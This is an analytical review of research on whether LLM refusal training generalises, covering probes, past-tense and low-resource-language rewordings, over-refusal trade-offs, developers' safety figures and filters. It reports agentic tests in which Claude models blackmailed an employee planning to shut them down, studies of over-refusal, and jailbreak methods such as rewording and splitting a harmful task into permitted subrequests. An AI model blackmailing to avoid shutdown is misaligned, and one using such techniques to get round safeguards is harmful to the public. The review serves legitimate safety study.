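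The separation also suggests how refusal can fail to generalise. Zhao and colleagues found that for some jailbreak prompts, the measure of refusal fell while the measure of harm stayed high. The network still distinguished these requests from harmless ones but did not refuse them.

### What a correlation inside a model can show

Many of these results come from probes, which are simple formulas that predict a property of a prompt from the model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain enough information to predict the property in the data tested, but the network may not use that information, and the probe may fail on different prompts.

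Vocabulary alone can make a probe look impressive. Suppose 95% of the harmful prompts in a test contain an alarming word, compared with 10% of the harmless ones. A probe that detects only the word, with ties counted as half, has an AUC of

(1 + 0.95 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.925.

A high score like this would not show whether the network represents harm. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), a probe for ten categories of harm had an average AUC of 0.903 after only the first block of layers. The network has done little processing by that point, so much of the information was probably in the vocabulary. However, the probe had to tell kinds of harm apart, which may be easier to do from words than telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

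Even a probe that detects harm may be of limited use. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compared probes with the models' own responses at the same false-alarm rate and found no advantage for the probes.

Interventions give better evidence about causes. If adding a direction to the model's activations raises refusals and adding random directions of the same size does not, the direction can influence refusal. But this does not prove that ordinary refusals arise in the same way, since researchers may push activations further than any real prompt would. Zhang and colleagues partly address this by measuring the push in multiples of the average shift that harm words cause.

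None of this evidence shows what training changed in the models. Zhang and colleagues note that they examined finished models and cannot say whether refusal training created the direction they found. Finding out would require measuring models at several points during training, or comparing models trained with and without particular data.

### Do languages share what tenses do not?

These methods are relevant to Andriushchenko and Flammarion's hypothesis that refusals carry over between languages but not between tenses because the model's internal representations are shared only across languages.

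*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found that a refusal direction estimated in one language had similar effects in others, as long as the model reliably refused harmful requests in the first language. The directions for different languages were also roughly parallel. Yoruba was the only language tested that clearly had little text available for training.

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik in a test of Qwen2.5-14B. The direction for Belarusian was closely aligned with the English one, but those for Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba diverged substantially. Ivanova also measured how well harmful and harmless prompts separate in each language, using the silhouette score. For each prompt this is

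s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the average distance to prompts of the same kind and b the average distance to prompts of the other kind. A score near 1 means that the groups are far apart, and a score near 0 means that they overlap. The averages were 0.356 for English, 0.169 for Belarusian, 0.085 for Yoruba, 0.065 for Tajik and 0.046 for Bashkir.

The order roughly matches the model's behaviour. It refused most often in English, less often in Belarusian and seldom in Tajik or Bashkir. With five languages and one model, this is weak evidence that poor separation causes the missing refusals. The model may understand Tajik and Bashkir badly, which would blur all kinds of distinctions. Machine translation may also have added confusion, although Ivanova checked the translations using knowledge of related languages.

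A model therefore seems to acquire shared representations for a language only when it has trained on enough text in that language. This also fits the rewording tests in which several models refused much less often in low-resource languages.

The language studies did not vary tense, so they do not test the second half of the hypothesis. The need for distinct representations also does not explain why refusals would carry over between languages but not between tenses. A model must represent past and present differently because they mean different things, but it must also represent French and English differently to reply in the right language. In both cases, the activations could differ in one respect and still share a signal of harm.

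A direct test would compare the same harmful requests in the present and past tense, measuring the model's internal signals of harm and refusal separately. If the harm signal fell in the past tense, the model would be failing to distinguish the reworded requests from harmless ones. If it stayed high while the refusal signal fell, the fault would lie in the link between recognising harm and refusing. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) makes the same distinction for requests in encoded text and notes that refusal rates alone cannot distinguish the two failures. A damaged harm signal needs more or better safety data, while an intact one needs a repair to the way the model uses it.

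## Retraining experiments: does a correction carry over?

To find out which part of a model's training produces a behaviour, researchers can fine-tune the same model on different data and compare the results. Such experiments also need to measure over-refusal, because a model that refuses everything would pass any test made up only of harmful requests.

### Refusing requests in the past tense

GPT-3.5 Turbo refused direct requests but answered many of them when they were reworded in the past tense. To see whether fine-tuning could correct this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion randomly split their 100 harmful requests in half. They made 394 past-tense rewordings from one half, paired each with the answer "Sorry, I can't help with that", and kept the other half for testing.

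The researchers also mixed in ordinary conversations from a public collection so that the model would not learn to refuse everything. All four training mixtures contained the same 394 refusals and differed only in the number of ordinary conversations. Each test request got up to 20 attempts. To measure over-refusal, they used 100 harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones.

| Refusals in the mixture | Ordinary conversations (approximate) | Past-tense compliance, GPT-4 judge | Past-tense compliance, Llama-3 70B judge | Over-refusal |
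|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | none | 74% | 47% | 3% |
| 2% | 19,300 | 24% | 10% | 6% |
| 5% | 7,500 | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 3,500 | 2% | 0% | 32% |
| 30% | 900 | 0% | 0% | 61% |

The original model's rates seem to cover all 100 requests, because 47% of 50 is not a whole number. The retrained models' rates cover the 50 test requests, so a result of 0% rules out only compliance rates above about 6%.

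Raising the share of refusals in the training data from 5% to 30% nearly tripled over-refusal without a clear gain in safety, since compliance was already close to zero. A developer would therefore have to choose between the 2% mixture, which leaves some compliance, and the 5% mixture, which causes a good deal of over-refusal. Even with the 2% mixture, the model did slightly better on both measures than Llama-3 8B, which complied with 27% of past-tense requests and refused 19% of the harmless ones. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect that more data would improve the trade-off further.

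The correction carried over to requests that were not in the training data. But the 100 requests cover ten categories of harm, and a random half almost certainly includes some from each. The test therefore used new requests about familiar kinds of harm, in the past-tense wording the model had just learned to refuse. The only other wording the researchers tried after retraining was direct requests, which the model already refused. The experiment cannot show whether learning to refuse past-tense requests also makes a model more careful about conditional or future-tense ones.

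They also did not report how the retrained models answered harmless questions about the past. A model that refused every question about what people used to do would refuse all the past-tense test requests, but it would also refuse a history student's harmless questions. The ordinary conversations probably discouraged the models from learning such a rule, though nobody tested this.

This approach needs new training examples for every weakness found. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that detecting harmful answers may be easier than covering every wording of a request.

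### How harmless phrases come to trigger refusals

Training on refusals can cause over-refusal because harmful requests also contain harmless phrases. A request for help with a fake testimonial video, for example, includes "can you help me" and "create a video". A model trained to refuse the request may associate any of these phrases with refusing. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls these harmless phrases refusal triggers.

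To test the idea, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each request in a safety training set and keep everything else. For example, an instruction to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving the documents legally and securely. GPT-4o also wrote three paraphrases of each cleaned-up request, each less similar to that request than the one before.

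The researchers then fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusals someone had previously removed. Training minimised

loss = α × (loss on refusals of harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on answers to harmless requests).

With α = 1, the model learned only from refusals and refused all the cleaned-up requests. This is weak evidence for triggers, because nothing in the data discouraged refusing everything. The results with α = 0.2 are more informative. The model refused 71% of the cleaned-up requests, 64% of the versions that could leave out one detail and 45% of the loosest paraphrases. Before training, it had refused fewer than 4% of each. The model refused less often as the requests became less like the training data, which the trigger explanation predicts, but it still often refused the loosest paraphrases.

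#### Matching the harmless examples to the harmful ones

The remedy is to put the cleaned-up requests into the training data with helpful answers. Xue and colleagues compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 from Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions. These are the results of supervised fine-tuning on the same Llama model:

| Test | Before training | With Alpaca | With matched examples |
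|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday prompts refused (Koala) | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| School maths problems refused (GSM8K) | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Harmless requests on harmful topics refused (JailbreakBench) | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| Alarming but harmless requests refused (OR-Bench, hard subset) | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
| Harmful requests not refused (SORRY-Bench) | 86% | 1% | 8% |

The matched examples greatly reduced over-refusal compared with Alpaca, although there were far fewer of them. Harmful requests got through somewhat more often, but still much less often than before training.

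Trigger phrases probably do not explain all of this. The model trained with Alpaca refused almost all school maths problems, which have little in common with requests for help with crime. This is probably because the safety data and Alpaca differ in many ways besides harm, such as topic and style. A model can learn to separate the two sets by any of these differences, and may then treat a maths problem as harmful. Matched examples make such shortcuts less useful, because the harmful and harmless requests differ mainly in whether they ask for something harmful.

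The similarity of the harmless examples also affected the trade-off. When Xue and colleagues made them from the loosest paraphrases, refusals of everyday prompts rose from 21% to 60%, while the share of SORRY-Bench requests that got through fell from 8% to 4%. With reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning, replacing Alpaca with matched examples cut refusals of JailbreakBench's harmless requests from 67% to 18%, but raised the share of SORRY-Bench requests that got through from 8% to 25%.

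The researchers write that their method brings refusals of harmless requests below the original level, but this happened in only two of 20 comparisons across four training set-ups and five sets of harmless prompts. They also identified refusals by searching for stock phrases, which is unreliable. They used only the original wordings from SORRY-Bench, so their results do not show how the method affects refusals of reworded requests.

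### Leaving out the stock refusal

All 394 refusals in the tense experiment were the same sentence. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, found that stock refusals like this can cause over-refusal. Xue and colleagues changed the harmless requests in the training data, whereas Kim and Kim kept the requests the same and changed the answers.

The researchers fine-tuned pretrained models on 1,024 general instructions and 256 harmful requests. Most answers in the safety data began with an apology and a refusal, then gave a reason. The researchers made versions of these answers with only the refusal, only the reason, and both. They also rewrote the reasons to either name the requested act, as in "Counterfeiting money is illegal", or refer to it only in general terms.

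An answer that gives only a reason can still decline a request. When the researchers asked how to blow up a house, a model trained on reasons alone replied that this was illegal and dangerous, and gave no instructions. When they asked how to blow up a balloon, the same model explained how. The model trained on refusals with reasons declined both requests.

These are the compliance rates of two of the four models they trained. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain harmful requests, while the prompts from XSTest and OKTest are harmless but sound harmful.

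| Model | Answers in the safety data | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct | XSTest | OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal and reason | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal only | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reason only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reason naming the act | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% |
| Mistral-7B | Refusal and reason | 1% | 0% | 49% | 55% |
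| Mistral-7B | Refusal only | 5% | 1% | 56% | 53% |
| Mistral-7B | Reason only | 4% | 6% | 75% | 77% |
| Mistral-7B | Reason naming the act | 6% | 8% | 83% | 85% |

Removing the stock refusal made both models much more willing to answer harmless requests. Compliance with MaliciousInstruct also rose, by 4 points in Llama and 6 in Mistral, so the improvement may come with some loss of safety. The trade-off is still much better than in the tense experiment, where the 5% mixture eliminated compliance but added 19 points of over-refusal.

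The refusal wording was only part of the problem. Kim and Kim also put "Thank you for asking!", which refuses nothing, in front of every reason in the safety data, and Llama's compliance with the harmless XSTest prompts fell from 71% to 44%. Compliance was 55% with 15 different refusal sentences, compared with 39% with only one. A fixed opening seems to make it easier for a model to link some feature of the request to a whole class of answers.

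#### Creating a trigger word on purpose

In another experiment, Kim and Kim tested whether training data could make a model refuse requests containing a particular word. They trained a separate model for each of five words: "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". In each model's training data, roughly 51 answers were to requests containing that model's word, and only those answers included a stock refusal. The other answers gave only reasons. They then tested every model on 50 harmless prompts for each word.

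For every word, the model trained with stock refusals for that word complied least often. If the refusals had made no difference, this would have happened by chance about once in 3,000 experiments. Compliance was between 6 and 17 points lower than the average of the other four models. On prompts with the word "money", compliance fell from 60% in the model trained only on reasons to 36% in the model trained with stock refusals for "money". It also fell to 42% in the four models trained with stock refusals for other words, so most of the drop to 36% had nothing to do with the word "money".

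Word-swap tests had shown that a single word can make a trained model refuse. Here the researchers produced that sensitivity by changing about a fifth of the safety training answers, which is direct evidence that training data can cause it.

#### Harder wordings

Kim and Kim also tested their models on four collections designed to get past refusals or to cover a wide range of unsafe requests. Llama's average compliance was 25% after training on refusals alone, 21% with refusals and reasons, and 20% with reasons alone. For Mistral the figures were 27%, 16% and 15%. Training on reasons seems to have helped refusals carry over to more difficult requests, especially in Mistral, and removing the stock refusal did not raise average compliance.

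These rates are well above the 1% to 5% on AdvBench, but the collections differ in topic as well as wording, so the rates do not measure how often a model would answer a reworded version of a request it had refused.

### Training on cases unlike the test

Anthropic's researchers found a related problem when they tested Claude models in fictional scenarios as agents for an organisation. The models could pursue their assigned goals by harmful means, such as blackmailing an employee who planned to shut them down. Nobody had asked them to do this, so the test measured what they did on their own initiative, not whether they refused a request. It still shows whether training carries over, because almost all the harmlessness training for the Claude 4 models had consisted of ordinary chats.

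Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios very similar to the test. In all the examples, the AI passed up the chance to misbehave. This helped surprisingly little:

| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | none | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
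| The same kind of scenarios, with ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million | about 3% |
| More scenarios with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

To get answers with more ethical reasoning, the researchers included instructions about values such as openness and respect for rules when they generated the examples, then removed the instructions before training. The AI did not take the opportunity to misbehave in either set of scenarios, but in the more effective set it more often discussed why the harmful option was wrong.

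The advice data was quite different from the test. A user described a dilemma, such as whether to weaken human control over a power grid's automatic defences, and the AI helped the user think it through. The AI itself had no opportunity to cause harm. Training on this data still worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios like the test.

Its success depended heavily on the content of the answers, as well as on the unfamiliar setting. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to match the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers skipped that step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time, hardly better than with no additional training.

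In a separate automated audit covering a wider range of misconduct, training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour, and the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in its released models. Training on such scenarios brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but in situations very different from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

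Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training directly on a test is risky, because it can lower the measured rate without making the model much safer in general.

#### Documents, stories and unused tools

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents instead of conversations. Some discussed Claude's constitution, and others were fictional stories about AIs that behaved well. With enough of this material, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In a smaller Claude model, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness.

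Another of their experiments is closer to refusal training. They began with reinforcement learning on chats in which the user made a harmful request or attempted a jailbreak. In some of these chats, they added descriptions of software tools and more varied system prompts, but left the user's request unchanged. Although the model never needed the tools, the added variety produced a small but significant improvement on the agent scenarios, much as more varied coin positions helped the agent in CoinRun.

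### What a model learned before fine-tuning

The same correction can also affect different models differently. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, using documents about how the models should behave. Two models trained on documents about different rules generalised to different values after identical fine-tuning. The fine-tuning examples were compatible with both sets of values, and the earlier documents influenced which set each model learned.

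Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, studied how such differences arise in two-layer networks. The networks learned to copy either the first or last symbol of a short string, and had to work out which from four examples. Some practised both tasks equally throughout, while others started with mostly one task and gradually moved to an equal mix. The researchers then trained each network to refuse one task and keep doing the other.

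Networks that had been trained equally on both tasks also refused the task they were supposed to keep performing, especially early in refusal training. Networks that had been trained unevenly showed little of this spillover. By switching off parts of the networks or swapping activations between them, the researchers found that equal training had produced one pathway for both tasks, while uneven training had produced largely separate pathways. Refusal training used these existing pathways.

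A copying task is very different from a request for help with theft, and only 22 of the 100 networks with equal practice learned both tasks well enough to include in the comparison. But if a large model processes a harmful request and its past-tense version through the same pathway, a refusal learned on one should carry over to the other. If it also uses that pathway for harmless questions about crime, the same training could cause over-refusal.

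### Comparing the experiments

Kutasov and colleagues show that alignment training can carry over to very different situations, but not that it usually does. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement by researchers who work with the models, and it fits both the successful and the unsuccessful attempts by Kutasov and colleagues.

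*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports more encouraging results. AI agents designed training methods for ten known problems, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with several turns of conversation, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, these were the most successful methods from a search, and researchers could already measure the problems well, so the results do not show how a typical correction generalises.

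The main experiments differ in ways that make their results hard to combine:

| What the researchers changed | Models | Most distant test | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added refusals of past-tense requests | GPT-3.5 Turbo | New requests in the same tense | Rose from 3% to between 6% and 61% |
| Matched harmless requests to harmful ones | Open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters | Other collections of harmful and harmless prompts | Lower than with Alpaca, usually higher than before training |
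| Removed stock refusals from the answers | Open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | Collections that include jailbreaks | Fell substantially |
| Trained on advice about dilemmas | Claude Sonnet 4 | Acting as an agent in fictional scenarios | Not reported |

Training and test differ by far the most in the advice experiment, which also used a much more capable model than the open ones. But without a measure of over-refusal, we cannot tell whether the model became better at recognising harm or more cautious in general. Its better audit score does not settle this, since a generally cautious model might also score well.

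The other three experiments did measure over-refusal, but their tests were closer to the training data. Kim and Kim's results show that a developer can reduce over-refusal without losing much safety, at least in small models. None of these experiments trained a model to refuse one rewording of a harmful request and then tested it on a different rewording of the same request.

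## Deployed models: what developers measure and publish

Outside researchers usually test a commercial model after its release, with whatever filters the company has placed around it. Developers can test the model earlier and without the filters. They publish some of the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. These reports cover newer models than most independent studies do, but each company chooses the prompts, the definition of a safe answer and which scores to publish.

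### Anthropic's tests of harmful and harmless requests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives detailed figures for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave the model single harmful prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. It measured the harmless response rate, the share of prompts for which the answer did not help with the requested harm. A second set of prompts covered the same areas and languages with requests that were on sensitive subjects but appropriate to answer.

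Anthropic ran both sets without a system prompt through its API, the direct connection that software developers use. It ran them again on its chat site, claude.ai, with a nearly final version of the site's system prompt. Its production filters were off in both cases.

| Model | Harmless responses, API | Harmless responses, claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
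| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

Fable 5.1 answered about one request in 19 on the API in a way that Anthropic counted as harmful, compared with one in 200 on claude.ai. Anthropic attributes the lower rate to the safety instructions in the system prompt. All four models also refused more harmless requests on claude.ai, but the increase was less than one percentage point for each.

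Fable 5.1 was therefore capable, in Shah and colleagues' sense, of handling most of the requests it got wrong on the API, but its training had not made the safer answer the default.

Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the API came from requests about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request but then give closely related practical detail meant to reduce harm. In one case it would not name a dose for injection but described how to inject more safely. Anthropic deliberately graded such answers strictly, and many of those it marked as failures discouraged drug use. Some of the 5% therefore reflects a judgement about how much detail is acceptable, rather than a failure to recognise that a request was harmful.

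The same pattern appears in neighbouring releases. Anthropic had already found that Opus 5 gave longer and more detailed answers than the company wanted in some conversations about reducing harm. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the one for Fable 5.1, reports a slightly lower harmless response rate for Opus 5.5 than for Opus 5, again mainly because of answers about illegal drugs. Partial help, which OpenAI's safe-completion training also encourages, is harder to grade than a plain refusal.

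### What an overall score can hide

Anthropic does not give the number of prompts alongside these scores, but it does give margins of error, from which one can make a rough estimate. If they are the usual 95% margins and the answers are independent, the number of answers is

n ≈ p(1 − p) × (1.96 / margin)²,

where p is the score. Fable 5.1's API score has a margin of 0.73 percentage points, which implies about 3,600 answers. Opus 5's margin of 0.16 points implies about 53,000. The number of different prompts may be much smaller, since Anthropic may have collected several answers to each. Even so, these samples are far larger than the 60 to 440 requests in most of the rewording tests.

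The test also seems repeatable. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are another pair of names for one model, and their API scores were 96.94% and 97.09%, a difference within the margin of error.

Even a precise average from a large sample can hide a weakness concentrated in one area and language. Sixteen areas and seven languages make 112 combinations. If each had the same number of prompts, a model could give harmful help with half the requests in one combination, such as fraud in Hindi, and with none elsewhere. Its harmless response rate would still be 99.55%, almost exactly Fable 5.1's score on claude.ai.

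Anthropic judged Opus 5.5 broadly comparable to Opus 5 on safety tests overall, but it improved in some areas and got worse in others. In Anthropic's tests of longer conversations, where a simulated user gradually steers towards something harmful, Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. When Opus 5.5 worked as an agent without production filters, it helped with legitimate security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often.

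All seven languages have plenty of training text, so the scores are weak evidence about languages like Hausa or Yoruba, where independent tests found some models' refusals less reliable. More importantly for generalisation, Anthropic does not report testing several wordings of the same request within a language. A model could score 99% on this test and still answer many of the same requests when they are reworded in the past tense.

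A near-zero over-refusal rate also depends on which prompts are tested. Opus 5 refused almost none of Anthropic's harmless requests on the API, but up to 15.7% of the harmless prompts from public collections in Jordan's tests. The public prompts were chosen because they tend to provoke refusals, while Anthropic's set probably contains many sensitive questions that nobody would expect a current model to decline. Fable 5.1 already scores 0% on Anthropic's set, so a later model could become better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones without any change in the score.

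Private prompts can't leak into the training data through other people's copies, as SORRY-Bench's did, but outsiders can't reword them and rerun the test. Anthropic also updates its tests between releases, and the scores it gives for older models differ from those it first published. Trends are therefore best judged by comparing models within one system card.

### Other companies' figures

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, which came out before GPT-6.2 Astra, on deliberately difficult requests from real users and from people trying to provoke unsafe answers. It reported that the model answered more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and made fewer unnecessary refusals. Difficult prompts are more informative than easy ones, but how a company selects them can affect the comparison. If OpenAI chose some of them because earlier models had handled them badly, an earlier model would look worse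 on this set than on a fresh one.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of jailbreaks asking for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and attributes the improvement to new training techniques. Astra's score is still well below 100%. This test is more relevant than Anthropic's single-prompt test to whether wording affects refusals, because a jailbreak changes how a request is worded. However, measuring how much the jailbreaks weakened refusals would also require the refusal rate for the same requests without them. The scores also don't show whether the new training helped with unfamiliar jailbreaks or mainly with kinds that OpenAI had included in it.

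Google publishes less. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* gives the results of automated safety tests only as changes from Gemini 3.0 Pro. On the main test of text answers, the change was 0.10 percentage points. That would matter a good deal if Gemini 3.0 Pro had failed on 0.2% of prompts, but hardly at all if it had failed on 20%. Google adds that unjustified refusals stayed low.

These figures cannot be used to rank the three companies. A 94.67% harmless response rate on Anthropic's prompts and a 91.5% refusal rate on OpenAI's jailbreaks measure different behaviour on different requests, and an answer can be harmless without being a refusal.

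### Filters around the model

A chatbot's behaviour also depends on software outside the model. OpenAI describes its safeguards as layers, with refusals trained into the model, classifiers that monitor the whole system, and later detection of misuse. An input filter checks a request before the model answers it, and an output filter checks the answer. Some filters, called activation classifiers, use the model's internal activity instead of the text. OpenAI added them for GPT-5.6 to detect cyber abuse, and they resemble the probes researchers use to study refusals.

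Companies can change these filters without retraining the model. According to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, customers can set the blocking thresholds of some filters, so two products built on the same Gemini model may block different requests. Google also notes that the filters "don't directly influence the model's behavior", so a blocked request is not evidence that the model has learned to refuse it.

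Filters, like the models they protect, can miss a harmful request when it is reworded. Suppose a filter gives each request a risk score from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.5. If a direct request scores 0.6 and its past-tense version scores 0.45, the filter blocks only the direct request, although both ask for the same thing. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the input filters on OpenAI's o1 models blocked far fewer past-tense requests than direct ones, possibly for this reason.

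If one rewording weakens both the filter and the model, the combined effect is larger than either effect alone. The share of requests that get help is

(1 − f) × c,

where f is the share that the filter blocks and c is the model's compliance rate on the rest. Take the o1 filters' rates for f, 78% for direct requests and 27% for past-tense ones, and suppose that the model complies with 10% of the direct requests that reach it and 50% of the past-tense ones. These two compliance rates are invented. The product would then help with 0.22 × 0.10, or 2.2%, of direct requests and 0.73 × 0.50, or 36.5%, of past-tense ones. The rewording makes the model five times as likely to help, but it makes the whole product almost 17 times as likely to. Two layers protect much better if their weaknesses differ.

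#### A missing refusal behind a working filter

A test of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026 shows how completely a filter can hide a change in the model. OpenAI gave the biosecurity organisation SecureBio several versions of the model, some with the biological filters switched off, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). One of SecureBio's tests is a request for help getting around a safeguard against biological misuse.

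| Version | Requests refused or blocked |
|---|---|
| Earlier pre-release models, filters off | 100% |
| First GPT-6.2 Astra version, filters off | 2.1% |
| Updated GPT-6.2 Astra version, filters off | 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra with production filters | 100% |

The first version had almost entirely stopped refusing a type of request that earlier models refused. In some cases it replaced the dangerous material in the request with something harmless and then helped. SecureBio considered this only a partial protection, because the same help could be useful with the dangerous material. The versions with production filters blocked every request, so testing only those versions would not have revealed the change.

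SecureBio reported the problem on October 30, and OpenAI supplied updated versions a week later. The new result shows that OpenAI could restore the refusal quickly. It is weaker evidence that the correction generalises, since SecureBio measured it on the same test that had exposed the problem, and Kutasov and colleagues found that such gains can be narrow. SecureBio argues that the model's refusals still matter because users may get past the filters with a jailbreak and companies may switch them off for trusted customers.

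Anthropic already varies its filters by user. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong filters for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing beneficial work in these fields can apply for Mythos. Mythos might therefore answer a request that Fable's filters block, even though their training is the same.

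Filters can also make a model look too cautious. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters block some harmless work, because the company chose a wide safety margin for a more capable model. They block legitimate defensive programming less than Fable 5's filters did, but more than Opus 5's. Anthropic measures over-refusal without these filters, so a security engineer could have far more requests blocked than they would expect from a score of 0%.

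### Attacks on the complete product

An outside security company, Gray Swan, also attacked Fable 5.1 with its cybersecurity safeguards in place. It used an automated attacker trained on many strategies for getting past refusals, and gave it 100 harmful questions and 100 that had both legitimate and harmful uses. The attacker obtained useful information on two of the mixed-use questions and none of the harmful ones. With no successes on 100 harmful questions, the 95% upper confidence bound on this attacker's success rate for similar questions is about 3%.

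This is much stronger evidence about wording than a single prompt per request would give, because the attacker could adapt its approach. But the test covers only one field, where Anthropic's filters are unusually strict, and the result doesn't separate the effect of the filters from that of the model's refusals.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours trying to reproduce attacks on publicly known software flaws. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the objective. The testers got further by splitting a task into smaller requests, each defensive or educational and allowed under Anthropic's policy. They produced a working attack in four of the ten sessions where they did this, always with the help of a second, weaker model that supplied the critical steps.

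Splitting a harmful task into several requests differs from rewording it, because no single request contains the whole task. A model that recognises a harmful request in any wording could still answer each part. Preventing this would require safeguards that connect related requests, even across separate conversations. OpenAI reports improving its safeguards' ability to do this for Astra.

### Holding back releases until filters improve

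On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Two months earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 with the safeguards developed for its most capable models, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

The pause makes general release depend on the quality of the filters, which suggests that Anthropic does not consider trained refusals sufficient protection for its next models. This is the company's judgement about risk, not a measurement of how well refusals generalise. Better filters would protect the public from some failures of refusal training, but would also make those failures harder for outsiders to detect, unless developers keep giving testers access to versions without the filters.
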